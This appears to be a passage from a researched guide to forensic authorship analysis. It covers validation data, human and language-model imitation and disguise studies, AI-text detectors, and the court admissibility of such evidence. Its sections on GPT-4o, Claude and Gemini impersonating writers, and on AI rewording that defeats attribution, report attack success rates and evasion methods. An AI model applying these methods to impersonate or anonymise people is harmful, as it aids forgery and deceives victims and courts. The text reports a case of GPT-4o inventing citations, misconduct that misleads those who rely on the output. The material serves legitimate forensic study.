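Validation means testing a method on cases with known answers. *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* requires the test to reproduce the conditions of the real case and to use relevant data. It then measures the effect of ignoring these requirements.

The researchers imagined a case in which Q is a review of a beauty product and K is a review of a film or television programme. They used Amazon reviews of about 700 to 800 words and a statistical model of the 140 most common words and punctuation marks. For each combination of topics, they made 1,776 same-author pairs and 1,776 different-author pairs.

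One experiment tested the method using only beauty and film reviews, the topics of the imagined case, and then using only other topics, as an analyst without such reviews might. In another, the test pairs were always beauty and film reviews, but the reference texts and calibration pairs came from other topics.

| Topics of the two reviews | Cllr when all the data are on these topics | Cllr for beauty and film pairs when only the reference and calibration data are on these topics |
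|---|---|---|
| Beauty, and film or television | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Groceries, and mobile phones | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Home and kitchen, and electronics | 0.53 | 1.29 |
| Any topics, chosen at random | 0.64 | 0.98 |

An analyst who tested the method on kitchen and electronics reviews would report a Cllr of 0.53 to the court, although the method's Cllr on texts like those in the case was 0.78. Testing on a random mixture would also make the method seem better than it was, even though it looks like the cautious choice.

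Using the wrong data to calculate the LRs did more damage. The method still ranked the beauty and film pairs about as well as before, and the lowest possible Cllr stayed at about 0.74. But the LRs became too extreme in both directions, including those that supported the wrong conclusion. Calibrating on kitchen and electronics reviews made the method worse than useless, probably because reviews on such similar subjects are easier to match. The fitted line would then treat the normal differences between one person's beauty and film reviews as signs of two authors.

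### How close the test data must be

*Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* takes the strict position that data from a different kind of text can mislead a court, and that adding variety to the data does not solve the problem. Its experiment supports this position, but covers only one method, one website and one pair of topics, which the researchers chose because they were very different.

Other forensic scientists doubt that the same validation requirements suit every method. *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* notes that Kirchhübel and colleagues, writing in 2023 about voice comparison by human experts, proposed tailoring validation to each type of analysis. The objection matters for authorship because a linguist who reads texts closely could never work through 3,552 pairs for one case. A reply to Kirchhübel's article, *A single test pair does not a method validation make*, appeared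 the same year.

Grant separates the general validity of a method from its validity in a particular case and thinks courts need evidence of both. He accepts that the PAN competitions give authorship analysis some general support, but they do not use forensic texts, calibrate methods to a case or deal with contextual bias. He also reports the US Department of Justice's objection to relying on a single error rate, because error rates vary greatly with the quality of the material. A linguist could still follow his proposal to validate a written protocol on a manageable number of cases, though a small test can reveal only frequent errors.

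Close matching probably matters more for calibration and test pairs than for reference texts. When Nini and colleagues took LambdaG's reference texts from the wrong genre, accuracy often fell, but Cllr never rose above 1 in any pairing of their twelve collections. Cllr did rise above 1 in the Amazon experiment, where the calibration pairs were also mismatched. *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* also cites a 2020 simulation by Ishihara in which a method needed only 40 to 60 authors to separate writers almost as well as it ever would, while calibration suffered more from the shortage of data. An examiner with limited time should therefore spend it finding good calibration and test pairs.

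No examiner can match every condition of a case, and what they usually lack is enough writing by other people. *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* reports that some of its contributors often receive large amounts of the defendant's writing in their casework, but still find it hard to collect enough text from a sufficient number of other authors.

An examiner can measure how much an imperfect match matters by repeating the Amazon experiment on a small scale, calibrating the method on one plausible collection, testing it on another, and then swapping them. If Cllr hardly changes, the choice between the collections is unlikely to affect the result much. If Cllr rises towards 1, the LR depends on a choice the examiner cannot defend, and the report should not give the LR as a number.

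## Handling disguised, imitated and AI-written text

Most tests of authorship methods use texts by people who had no reason to hide their identity. The writer of a threat or a forged suicide note may disguise their own style, imitate someone else's, or have an AI tool do the writing. The questioned text may then not show its author's ordinary habits, which every method of comparison relies on.

### What deception does to a verifier

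Writers who disguise their style change their own habits to avoid being recognised. This makes Q less like their K texts, so a verifier is more likely to miss a true match. Imitating another person's habits makes Q more like that person's K texts, which raises the risk of a false positive. The same text can cause either error, depending on whose writing the examiner compares it with. For example, the emails Jamie Starbuck wrote in his wife's name could have seemed too unlike his own writing or too much like hers.

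The mere possibility of deception weakens the evidence. Suppose an examiner who has calibrated on honest texts finds Q's features 100 times more probable if someone else wrote it than if the candidate did. Now suppose there is a one in ten chance that the candidate, if they wrote Q, would have disguised it so well that it looked like anybody's work. The features are then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109 times as probable if the candidate wrote Q as if someone else did, so the evidence against authorship falls from 100 to 1 to about 9 to 1. Likewise, an LR of 100 in favour of authorship falls to about 9 if there is a one in ten chance that any other writer would have imitated the candidate perfectly. The probability that someone tried to deceive depends on motive and opportunity, which are matters for the court, but an examiner can show how much the LR changes with that probability.

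### People disguising their style or copying a novelist

*Adversarial Stylometry* (Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, 2012) reports a well-known experiment on deliberate deception, with 45 participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person supplied at least 6,500 words of formal writing, such as essays and reports, and then wrote two new passages of about 500 words. In one, they described their neighbourhood in a style meant to hide their identity. In the other, they described their day in the style of the novelist Cormac McCarthy, after reading an extract from *The Road*. The whole task took about an hour.

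The researchers trained three attribution methods on the formal writing and tested them with 5 to 40 candidate authors. On disguised passages, the accuracy of two methods fell to about the level of random guessing, and only the strongest method, which used 557 features, stayed above it. When the researchers added McCarthy to the candidates, the methods attributed the imitations to him up to 67 per cent of the time. The strongest method made this error about half as often as the others.

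Many participants said they had disguised their style by "dumbing down" their writing, and their sentences were measurably shorter and their words simpler than usual. A Q that is much plainer than K may therefore be a disguise, though people also write plainly when they are angry, hurried or typing on a phone.

The original experiment had no control group. The attribution methods had been trained on essays and reports, so a personal description of a neighbourhood would have been harder to attribute even if the writer had not tried to disguise their style. *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2022) describes a new version in which 65 people all answered the neighbourhood prompt. They were randomly assigned to disguise their style, imitate McCarthy, or write without either instruction. Disguise and imitation each cut accuracy to around 20 per cent with ten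 candidates, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, but the original study had overstated their effect.

Both experiments tested attribution from a list of candidate authors, so they do not show how often a verifier would be wrong about a single suspect. McCarthy is also easy to imitate because his style is distinctive. Someone who wants to frame a colleague first has to learn the colleague's writing habits.

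Brennan and colleagues concluded that nobody should rely on stylometry in sensitive cases unless the chance of an altered style is negligible. Taken literally, that would exclude most anonymous threats. Their results suggest a less drastic policy, because some methods resisted disguise and imitation much better than others. An examiner can include disguised and imitated texts in the validation and report how well the chosen method performs on them.

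### GPT-4o as an imitator

In principle, a language model can copy habits that a human impersonator would never notice. Zeng and Nini tested whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, does so well enough to deceive forensic methods. They gave it samples of a target's writing and a text by someone else, and asked it to rewrite that text as the target would have written it. They used emails by 76 Enron employees, text messages and chats by 46 people, and tweets by 60 people in the UK.

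The four prompting conditions ranged from minimal to elaborate:

- a one-sentence request
- detailed instructions that the model had first written for itself
- a role as a specialist in mimicry, with a checklist of linguistic features
- a process in which the model produced several plans and drafts and selected the best

Six verifiers then compared each imitation with the target's real writing. AdHominem, LUAR and STAR were neural. The other three were LambdaG, n-gram tracing (which measures how many runs of nine characters two texts share) and a version of the Impostors method. The researchers used logistic regression to convert all the scores into likelihood ratios.

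The great majority of the likelihood ratios (LRs) pointed to different authors. STAR gave the strongest evidence against shared authorship, while AdHominem's LRs were mostly close to neutral. Across the verifiers, LRs were closest to neutral for emails and furthest from neutral for tweets. No prompting condition was consistently better than the others, so elaborate prompts improved the imitations little compared with a single-sentence prompt.

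Zeng and Nini also compared how often each verifier rejected an imitation with how often it rejected a genuine text by another person. STAR and LUAR rejected imitations more often in all three collections. On the emails, the rejection rate was 69 per cent higher for imitations with LUAR and 40 per cent higher with n-gram tracing. Part of the reason is that LUAR rejected at most 59 per cent of the genuine emails by other people, since a higher rate could not have risen by 69 per cent. LambdaG and the Impostors method rejected slightly fewer imitations than genuine texts in every collection, so they did occasionally accept GPT-4o's imitations as genuine.

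The imitations failed at least partly because they were too varied. Whichever prompt the researchers used, GPT-4o's versions contained a wider range of words and fewer repeated patterns than the targets' own texts. N-gram tracing looks for repeated sequences that the imitations lacked.

STAR and LUAR are harder to interpret. Zeng and Nini think these networks may have been reacting partly to machine-like writing in general, rather than to the absence of one person's habits. This would matter if a suspect had used GPT-4o to write their own threat, because a network that rejects machine-like text would output "different authors" and wrongly help to clear them.

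The experiment covers only an unskilled impersonator using one model. It used a single source text for each collection, whereas a real forger would write about things the victim might plausibly have mentioned. It did not test human readers, so an imitation that every verifier rejects might still deceive the victim's family.

### Other models and stronger attacks

The choice of GPT-4o probably made the imitations easier to reject. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), models imitated ordinary writers from five samples, and 17 per cent of GPT-4o's emails passed as human text, compared with 54 per cent of those by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. For news articles, blogs and Reddit posts, GPT-4o stayed below 1 per cent while Gemini reached about 20 per cent. These figures measure passing as human, which is easier than passing as a particular person, but the gap between the models shows that a result for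 one may not hold even for others of the same period.

More determined attackers have done better. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) calls the threat to verifiers "contested" and contrasts Zeng and Nini's results with those of Alperin and colleagues, who used open models and more strategic attacks in 2025. Their attacks succeeded in up to 92 per cent of attempts at disguise and up to 78 per cent of attempts at imitation, though a typical attempt would succeed less often. These results show that a verifier's record against simple requests to a chatbot is a poor guide to how well it resists a deliberate attack.

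Desai and colleagues tested imitation as part of their work on naming authors from memory, which used much newer models. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit accounts, giving it only the username and the forum. They then gave each comment back to Opus 5.5 and asked who had written it.

| What Opus 5.5 knew about the account | Accounts | Accounts it named from at least one imitation |
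|---|---|---|
| Rated the name familiar and could identify real comments | 166 | 74 (45%) |
| Rated the name familiar but could not identify real comments | 219 | 9 (4%) |
| Could identify real comments but did not rate the name familiar | 31 | 5 (16%) |
| Neither | 149 | 0 |

These figures are consistent with Zeng and Nini's, because the two tests measure different things. GPT-4o had to learn a private person's habits from a few samples, while Opus 5.5 had already learned about some of the Reddit users in training. Opus 5.5 never succeeded with accounts that it neither recognised nor found familiar. GPT-4o also had to keep the content of someone else's text, whereas Opus 5.5 could choose subjects that the user often discussed. Opus 5.5 judged its own imitations, and may have looked for the same clues that it had put in. An independent verifier that compared the comments with the user's real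 ones might have rejected many of them.

Even so, the result changes who is at risk, because a forger does not need private letters to imitate a prolific blogger whose writing was in the model's training data. Neither experiment shows how well a 2026 model given a private person's messages would do against LambdaG or STAR, which is the most important question in casework.

### Rewriting a text with AI

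Someone who wants to stay anonymous can also ask an AI tool to reword a text. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite human texts so that the meaning stayed the same but the style became harder to identify. They made two versions of each text and measured how often a model could still name the author.

| Texts | Model naming the author | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon | about 41% | about 15% |
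| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Reddit comments | Gemini 4 Argon | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Stories | Gemini 4 Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Research papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Rewording protected the private reviewers far more than it protected paper and story authors. A reworded paper still describes the same project, and a reworded story keeps its plot, so the content still points to the author. The large drop for reviews may also be partly due to the small sample, since six people wrote all of them. Fame also limited the protection. Opus 5.5 rated the writers of 34 stories very familiar. It named the writer for 32 of these stories before rewording and for an average of 27.5 afterwards.

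These tests concern naming an author from memory, where a text's content helps. A verifier that masks topic words relies on style alone, so rewording should reduce its accuracy more. An examiner who suspects that someone has reworded Q should therefore give little weight to a finding that its style differs from the candidate's.

### Whose habits remain in a shared text

Many people who write with AI don't mean to deceive anyone. They ask for a draft and edit it until it sounds right. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao et al., 2026) studied this with 81 people and writing tasks in which personal style matters, such as wedding vows and apology letters. For some tasks, participants listed the details they wanted to include, then edited a draft by OpenAI's o4-mini. For others, they wrote without help. The researchers used LUAR to measure how similar the texts were in style.

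Editing moved the drafts about half a standard deviation towards the participants' unaided writing. But the edited texts were still about 1.4 standard deviations closer to AI text than to their editors' unaided writing. They were also more similar to other participants' edited texts than to their editors' unaided writing.

Some personal habits survived, and each edited text was closer to its editor's own writing than to other people's unaided writing. Participants changed "cozy" to "comfortable" and "assistance" to "help", switched to British spelling or added religious phrases. Unconventional punctuation and apparent typing errors brought a text particularly close to its editor's usual style. These traces may interest a linguist who reads closely, but they are scattered through a text whose grammar and rhythm come mostly from the model.

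The study is a limited guide to casework because its texts were short and about invented events, and because participants wrote their unaided texts on different tasks from those they edited, which would make the two less alike anyway. Still, the pattern could cause a verifier to miss a match if K is unaided and the candidate edited an AI draft to make Q. If different people edited AI drafts to make K and Q, the verifier may mistake the model's style for that of a single author. In that case the reference population has to include AI-assisted texts, or the analyst will mistake common features of AI writing for rare ones.

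Asking the candidate does not settle whether the wording is theirs. Participants judged their edited texts to be just as true to their personal style as their unaided ones, so a person can sincerely say that a letter is in their own words when a model chose most of them.

### Who wrote the words and who had the ideas

AI assistance can separate who supplies a text's ideas from who writes its words. One person may decide what to say and let a model write it, while another may take a plot or an argument from a model and write it up alone. In August 2026 Pangram, a commercial AI detector, labelled an opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller in the *Wall Street Journal* as entirely AI-generated. He replied, "Of course I used AI", and the paper's opinion editor said nobody could doubt that the views were Druckenmiller's.

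*IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that judges whether a text's ideas, meaning its claims, events and organisation, came from a human or an AI. The researchers used a million web documents that Pangram had labelled as human or AI. Language models reduced each document to an outline, a list of short descriptions of what each part does and says, and then reworded the outline to remove traces of the original phrasing. The researchers trained a network to predict Pangram's label from the outline alone. The method is the reverse of content masking, because it discards the wording and keeps the subject matter.

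IdeaLens was tested on documents that AI models wrote from human plans of increasing detail. It labelled 94.9 per cent of the documents as AI when the model had received only a topic, and 6.8 per cent when the model had a full human outline. Pangram labelled 92.4 per cent of the documents written from full human outlines as AI, correctly, because a model had written the words. When the plans came from AI, IdeaLens labelled more than 96 per cent of the documents as AI at every level of detail.

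In another test, 17 computer scientists wrote 50 stories in their own words from AI-generated outlines. IdeaLens labelled 68 per cent of them as AI, compared with 8 per cent for Pangram. Most of the stories IdeaLens missed contained fantasy or speculative elements, and their writers had generally added their own events or details.

The detector rarely mistakes human writing for AI output, and it flagged only one of 10,000 web documents from before ChatGPT. But it was trained only on documents of at least 500 words, and its two labels, human and AI, do not suit ideas that a person and a model developed together. IdeaLens also gave Druckenmiller's ideas a 98.3 per cent probability of being AI-generated, though Rajendhran and colleagues warn that this is not direct evidence of how he wrote the piece. Such a score can give an examiner reason to ask for drafts and chat logs, but it cannot replace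 them.

### Asking a model whether a text is AI-written

Without special training, general-purpose models can now judge who wrote a document's prose and who came up with its ideas. Desai and colleagues tested this by giving models one document at a time. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o got both answers right 27 per cent of the time, compared with about 91 per cent for the best current models. The table shows the share of correct answers for two of these models and, on the question of ideas, for IdeaLens.

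| Type of text | Words: Claude Fable 5.2 | Words: Gemini 4 Carbon | Ideas: Claude Fable 5.2 | Ideas: Gemini 4 Carbon | Ideas: IdeaLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human words, human ideas | 100% | 99.6% | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Human words, AI ideas | 100% | 100% | 98.0% | 62.0% | 68.0% |
| AI words, AI ideas | 96.5% | 96.5% | 89.2% | 93.7% | 83.8% |
| AI words, human ideas | 81.2% | 78.6% | 99.3% | 98.0% | 93.4% |

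The figures for words in the last row are low partly because the tests count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, even if the model changed only one word in fifty.

An answer of "human" is therefore weaker evidence of unaided writing than it appears. On these figures, Gemini 4 Carbon is about 28 times as likely to answer "human" for an unaided human text as for a fully AI-written one, but only about five times as likely as for a human text that a model has polished or rewritten.

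An answer of "AI" is much stronger evidence. On a larger set of 9,687 English texts known to be human, Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly labelled the prose of one as AI, and Pangram made no such mistake. That difference is too small to rank the two detectors, and Gemini 4 Carbon's true error rate could plausibly be as high as one in 2,000. Of 812 recent news articles that Pangram labelled human, Gemini 4 Carbon labelled 0.5 per cent as AI, and nobody can be sure which detector was right. The documents in the study averaged about 750 words, so the error rate for a sixty-word threatening message may be quite different.

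Dates in a text rarely decide a model's verdict, but an explanation that cites one is a sign that the verdict may be wrong. When Opus 5.5 cited a date as evidence that a text predated AI writing tools, its accuracy in judging whether a human or an AI wrote the words fell from 80.3 to 35.4 per cent on AI-written texts with human ideas.

Some models can also identify which company's AI wrote a text. Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8 per cent of texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35.1 per cent of texts by models from eight other companies. Three of the detectors attributed nearly all texts by Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, to Anthropic's Claude. Even a correct answer is weak evidence of who typed the request. Suppose 40 per cent of the people who might have sent an AI-written letter use Claude. Finding that Claude wrote it is then at most 2.5 times as probable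 if a particular Claude user sent it as if another of those people did.

### Checks before assuming one unaided writer

The examiner should first find out how Q was written, because records are better evidence of this than style. Earlier drafts, edit history and logs of chatbot conversations can show who typed what. If Q reliably dates from before late 2022, when ChatGPT was released, AI drafting is unlikely, though disguise remains possible.

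The K texts need the same scrutiny. A candidate's recent work emails may be largely AI-written while their older ones are not, and mixing them will make the candidate's style seem more variable than it is. The examiner can run an AI detector on Q, K and the reference texts, then test the detector on writing of the same kind and length whose origin is certain. If it often flags the candidate's own handwritten letters, for example, its result for Q is of no use.

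Differences within Q also matter. A polished letter with one rough paragraph full of specific grievances may be an AI draft to which a person added that paragraph. Such a paragraph is usually too short for a verifier, but a linguist can still compare its spelling and phrasing with K.

If someone may have imitated the candidate, the examiner should ask who had access to the candidate's writing and whether the candidate has published enough for a language model to have learned their style. The examiner should suspect imitation if a text overuses one of the candidate's conspicuous habits but lacks less noticeable ones, such as where they usually put commas, unless the text is too short for those habits to appear.

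The examiner can measure how often disguise and imitation mislead the verifier by adding deceptive texts to the validation pairs. To test imitation, the examiner can have a current language model rewrite other people's texts in the candidate's style, then count how often the verifier gives them a likelihood ratio at least as high as the questioned text's. To test disguise, the examiner can have the model reword some of the candidate's undisputed texts, then count how often the verifier misses the true match. The examiner should run these tests on a secure system and repeat them when a stronger model appears.

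If the checks leave real doubt, the examiner has to change the hypotheses. "The candidate wrote Q" can mean that the candidate wrote it unaided, edited an AI draft or only asked for the text, and each of these would lead to different features in Q. An LR based on unaided K and reference texts applies only to the first case, and the examiner has to say so. If a model wrote nearly all of Q, comparing styles cannot show who asked for it.

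## Presenting and judging authorship evidence in court

Even when an examiner has tested a result, the judge decides whether the jury may hear the testimony (admissibility), and the jury decides how much it counts (weight). The rules on admissibility differ between countries, and judges have applied them inconsistently to linguists.

### The American tests

American courts long followed *Frye v. United States* (1923), which admitted a scientific technique only if specialists in its field generally accepted it. New York and Illinois still use this test. The US Supreme Court replaced it in the federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects. Federal judges now have to examine the method themselves, and the Court suggested what they might consider:

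- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether other specialists have reviewed it
- how often it gives wrong answers
- whether standards govern its use
- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it

*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) concerned an engineer who judged by sight and touch why a tyre had failed. The US Supreme Court held that judges must check the reliability of expert testimony based on experience as well as scientific testimony, though they may choose which reliability factors suit the subject. The same requirement therefore applies to a linguist who relies on close reading.

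Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert testimony to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, use reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. The last requirement is often the hardest to meet in authorship cases, because a method that works on long chat logs may fail on a sixty-word threat.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, says Rule 702 was amended in 2023 because many judges were admitting doubtful expert testimony and leaving the jury to weigh its faults. The side calling the expert must now show that the testimony more likely than not meets all four of the rule's requirements. A judge who admits an authorship analysis under this standard finds only that it meets those requirements, not that the suspect more likely than not wrote the text.

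In its note on the amendment, the committee advised forensic experts not to claim complete certainty when their method is subjective, and told judges to obtain an error rate where possible. By February 2026, Arizona, Kentucky, Louisiana, Michigan and Ohio had adopted matching rules, according to NACDL (2026), the US association of criminal defence lawyers.

### What American judges have let linguists say

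In 1976 the judge in Patricia Hearst's bank robbery trial refused to let the psychologist Margaret Singer testify that Hearst, a kidnapped newspaper heiress, had not composed the statements she recorded for her captors. Two decades later, a federal judge upheld the search of Theodore Kaczynski's cabin, which the FBI had justified partly by comparing his letters with the Unabomber manifesto. But a search warrant requires only probable cause, a much lower standard than proof at trial, and Kaczynski pleaded guilty before a jury could hear the comparison.

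*United States v. Van Wyk* (2000) set the pattern for later cases. Prosecutors in New Jersey wanted James Fitzgerald, an FBI agent who had worked on the Unabomber comparison, to testify that the defendant had written threatening letters. The judge let him point out similarities and differences between the known and questioned writings, but not say who wrote the letters. In reasoning close to the *Daubert* factors, the judge found that the field had no known error rate, recognised standard, meaningful peer review or system for accrediting experts.

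An Illinois judge set a similar limit in 2011, when Christopher Coleman stood trial for murdering his wife and two sons. The judge let the linguist Robert Leonard describe what Coleman's writings had in common with threats found before and after the killings, but did not let him name Coleman as the author of the threats. An appeal court upheld the conviction in 2014.

Letting an expert describe similarities between texts without naming an author prevents overclaiming, but it can still mislead jurors, who cannot tell how many other writers share those similarities. A likelihood ratio would account for how common the similarities are, also without naming an author, and it would require the kind of test data that the judge in *Van Wyk* found missing.

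In *Ceglia v. Zuckerberg*, Paul Ceglia claimed that a 2003 contract entitled him to a large share of Facebook, and he quoted emails that Mark Zuckerberg had supposedly sent him. Facebook's lawyers hired the linguist Gerald McMenamin, who compared eleven habits of spelling, punctuation and grammar in the disputed emails with those in 35 emails known to be Zuckerberg's. He concluded that Zuckerberg probably had not written the disputed emails. In 2013 a magistrate judge found that the contract was a forgery and recommended dismissing the suit. The decisive evidence was physical and digital, including an earlier copy of the contract that did not mention Facebook. The outcome is consistent with McMenamin's opinion, but other courts can learn little from it about how often his method is wrong.

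Carole Chaski, who classifies texts statistically by their grammatical structures, has had mixed results. In a North Carolina case from the early 1990s, she compared suicide notes on a computer disk with writings by the dead man and his roommates. Her analysis pointed to one roommate, Joseph Mannino, whom a jury convicted of involuntary manslaughter. In the Yukos litigation, the Dutch appeal court largely accepted the criticisms of her analysis. Her success in the first case did not show that her method would work in the second, because the North Carolina investigators had a handful of possible authors who each wrote alone, whereas the Yukos award was drafted jointly.

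### England and Wales

English criminal courts admit expert opinion on matters outside a jury's ordinary experience if the opinion has a sufficiently reliable basis. Since 2014 the Criminal Practice Directions have listed what judges should consider, including the quality of the data, the margin of uncertainty, whether other experts have reviewed the method, and whether the expert followed established practice. Under the Criminal Procedure Rules, an expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the side that is paying, and the expert must disclose anything that might undermine the opinion. For example, a linguist who tried three reference populations and got a contrary result from one of them would have to disclose that result.

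In 2000, the Court of Appeal considered the case of Eddie Gilfoyle, whom a jury had convicted of murdering his wife. She had left a suicide note. The court refused to hear a "psychological autopsy" of her by the psychologist David Canter, partly because there were no criteria for judging whether such an opinion was right.

Likelihood ratios have had a mixed reception. In *R v T* (2010), a murder case involving shoe marks, the Court of Appeal criticised an expert for using a formula without sufficiently reliable data, and discouraged such calculations outside DNA and perhaps other fields with a firm statistical base. The Forensic Science Regulator, by contrast, wants examiners to assess their findings under both hypotheses. The two positions are compatible if the examiner compares the hypotheses in every case but gives a number only when suitable test data support it.

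The regulator's code of practice has had statutory force since October 2023. A court may take a breach of the code into account. Compliance does not make an opinion admissible, so a linguist still has to satisfy the judge that the particular analysis is reliable.

### How the courts came to hear cusum

The cusum (cumulative sum) technique, which A. Q. Morton promoted, reached the Court of Appeal before anyone had properly tested it. The analyst counts the words in each sentence, subtracts the average, and keeps a running total of the differences. The analyst then does the same for a supposed habit, such as using two- and three-letter words, and plots both totals on one chart.

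Suppose three sentences have 10, 20 and 30 words, of which 4, 6 and 11 are short. The average sentence has 20 words, so the running total of differences from that average is −10, −10, 0. The average number of short words is 7, so the same running total for short words is −3, −4, 0. Morton theorized that lines plotting the two totals would follow each other closely if one person wrote the whole text and would separate where a second writer took over.

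The way an analyst scales a cusum chart partly determines whether its two lines seem to separate. There was no agreed rule for how large a gap mattered, and an analyst who got an unclear result with short words could try another habit, such as the use of words beginning with a vowel. The theory also required each person to use the chosen habit at a constant rate, but psychologists at Glasgow tested this in 1994 and found that people do not.

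In July 1991 Morton's evidence helped Thomas McCrossen win his appeal in London, and within months lawyers had used cusum in trials in Leicester and Dublin. In a test on a 1993 television programme, the technique failed to distinguish the writing of England's Lord Chief Justice from that of a convicted criminal.

A blind trial of cusum on a few dozen texts would have exposed the problem before the appeal. Instead, the judges heard a confident expert who had clear charts but no error rate, and the critical studies came too late to help them. The prosecution service later refused to use any linguistic evidence of authorship, which harmed analysts who had never used cusum. Courts could repeat the mistake with AI tools, which reach the public faster than researchers can test them.

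### Canada and claims of AI forgery

Under *R. v. Mohan* (1994), Canadian judges ask whether expert evidence is relevant and necessary and whether the witness is properly qualified. For novel science, they also examine its reliability, using factors that the Supreme Court of Canada borrowed from *Daubert* in 2000.

*What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) summarises the Council's guidance on digital evidence that may involve AI. The guidance is not binding. It applies existing law to the risks that a party may present fabricated evidence as genuine or dismiss genuine evidence as fake. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police camera footage. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that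 the province is also drafting civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, with the text expected in November 2026.

The American committee has a working draft of a similar rule, 901(c), which covers text as well as video. At present, the side presenting an item only has to offer enough evidence for a jury to find it genuine. Under the draft, if an opponent alleged AI fabrication and produced evidence of it, the presenting side would have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic.

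The committee has not proposed the rule, because courts have seen few such disputes. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that 15 of 931 federal judges surveyed had faced a deepfake challenge.

Authorship analysis could help either side. If a man denies writing a threatening email and says that a chatbot imitated him, proof that chatbots can imitate people is not evidence that one wrote this email. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily anyone can fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. Signs of imitation in the email itself would be a more relevant reason to doubt that he wrote it, especially if records also showed that someone else had access to his account.

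### Four kinds of evidence against the *Daubert* factors

The table shows how the factors apply to a linguist's close reading, a statistical method (LambdaG), a trained network (LUAR) and a chatbot's answer. The error rates come from the tests by Nini and colleagues, and LUAR's are for texts in their original wording.

| Factor | Close reading | LambdaG | LUAR | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Possible with blind trials, but rare | Many collections, and an analyst can add pairs like those in the case | Many collections, with results that change greatly with topic | Possible only while the same version is available |
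| Error rate | Unknown for most linguists | 4.5% on chat logs, 29.5% on news | 4.8% on chat logs, 38.6% on Stack Exchange | Varies with the prompt, the text and how much the writer has published |
| Peer review | Published theory and case studies | Published tests, mostly by its inventors | Published tests by several groups | Outside studies, often of older versions |
| Standards | Few, and linguists choose their own features | Fixed calculation, but analysts choose the reference texts | Fixed network, but no agreed way to calibrate it | No agreed prompts or settings |
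| Acceptance | Long use and continuing disagreement | New, with little casework behind it | Common in research, less so in casework | Little as a forensic method |

LambdaG has the best case for admission, but 4.5 per cent is the wrong figure for an expert to quote for a disputed newspaper article. Even if the method works well on other texts, its results on texts like Q and K may be poor enough to justify excluding it.

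Close reading does worst on error rates, but it is the easiest method to challenge because jurors can examine the same features of the text as the linguist, such as semicolons. A colleague can also give the linguist a blind test using texts whose authors are known.

A court could admit LUAR's scores even though they come without an explanation. In a draft note on AI evidence, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules says that a court should usually reject a process that nobody can explain, but that an expert may overcome this by describing the training and presenting validation studies with a low error rate. Because LUAR's accuracy depends heavily on subject matter, its validation studies would have to include texts on the same topics as the case.

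A chatbot's answer is the weakest candidate for evidence in court. If a laboratory runs an open model, keeps it unchanged and tests it on hundreds of suitable pairs of texts, the result is closer in strength to that of a trained network. A name that a commercial chatbot produces from memory is better used as a lead. Detectives can look for drafts, account records or other writings by the person it names, and present that evidence instead.

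### Reproducing the result and cross-examining the expert

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a financial expert in a New York estate case used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to check his calculations. He could not remember his prompt or explain how Copilot reached its answer. The judge typed a simple investment question into Copilot on three court computers and received three slightly different figures. He ruled that the court must hold a hearing on AI-generated evidence before admitting it.

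A chatbot's answers about authorship are hard to check, and it may give different names for the same text. A saved transcript proves only what the model answered on one day. To learn how often it gives that answer, the opposing expert needs the exact prompt, settings and model version, but the company may have changed or withdrawn that version before trial. An examiner who plans to testify should therefore use software that both sides can keep a copy of, and save every result, including the unhelpful ones.

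Undisclosed training data are also a problem, because a model trained on the suspect's blog may identify the suspect from memorised text when it appears to be comparing styles. The committee's draft note advises judges to ask whether the training data represent the population in the case, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to the system, for example through research licences. A company that sells a secret model can rarely answer the first question in detail. Independent tests on texts written after the model's release would partly make up for the missing detail.

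Lawyers can question the person who chose a program and show the jury any contradictory outputs, though they can't cross-examine the program itself. The committee's draft note also suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that a result is reliable just because a machine produced it.

Grant recommends dividing the work between two people to reduce bias, but this creates a difficulty in American criminal trials. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an expert violates a defendant's right to confront witnesses by telling the jury what an absent analyst reported in order to support the expert's own opinion. Lower courts disagree about whether an expert may rely on such a report without disclosing it. An American prosecutor who used the arrangement from the Starbuck case should expect to call the analyst as well as the author of the report.

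Experts also have to be careful how they write their reports. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), a federal judge in Minnesota excluded a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford specialist in online deception, because it cited articles that GPT-4o had invented. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes another expert who used ChatGPT to help create a report in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit. A linguist who lets a chatbot draft an authorship report makes it easy for the other side to attack the report, even if the analysis is sound.

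### Proposed Rule 707

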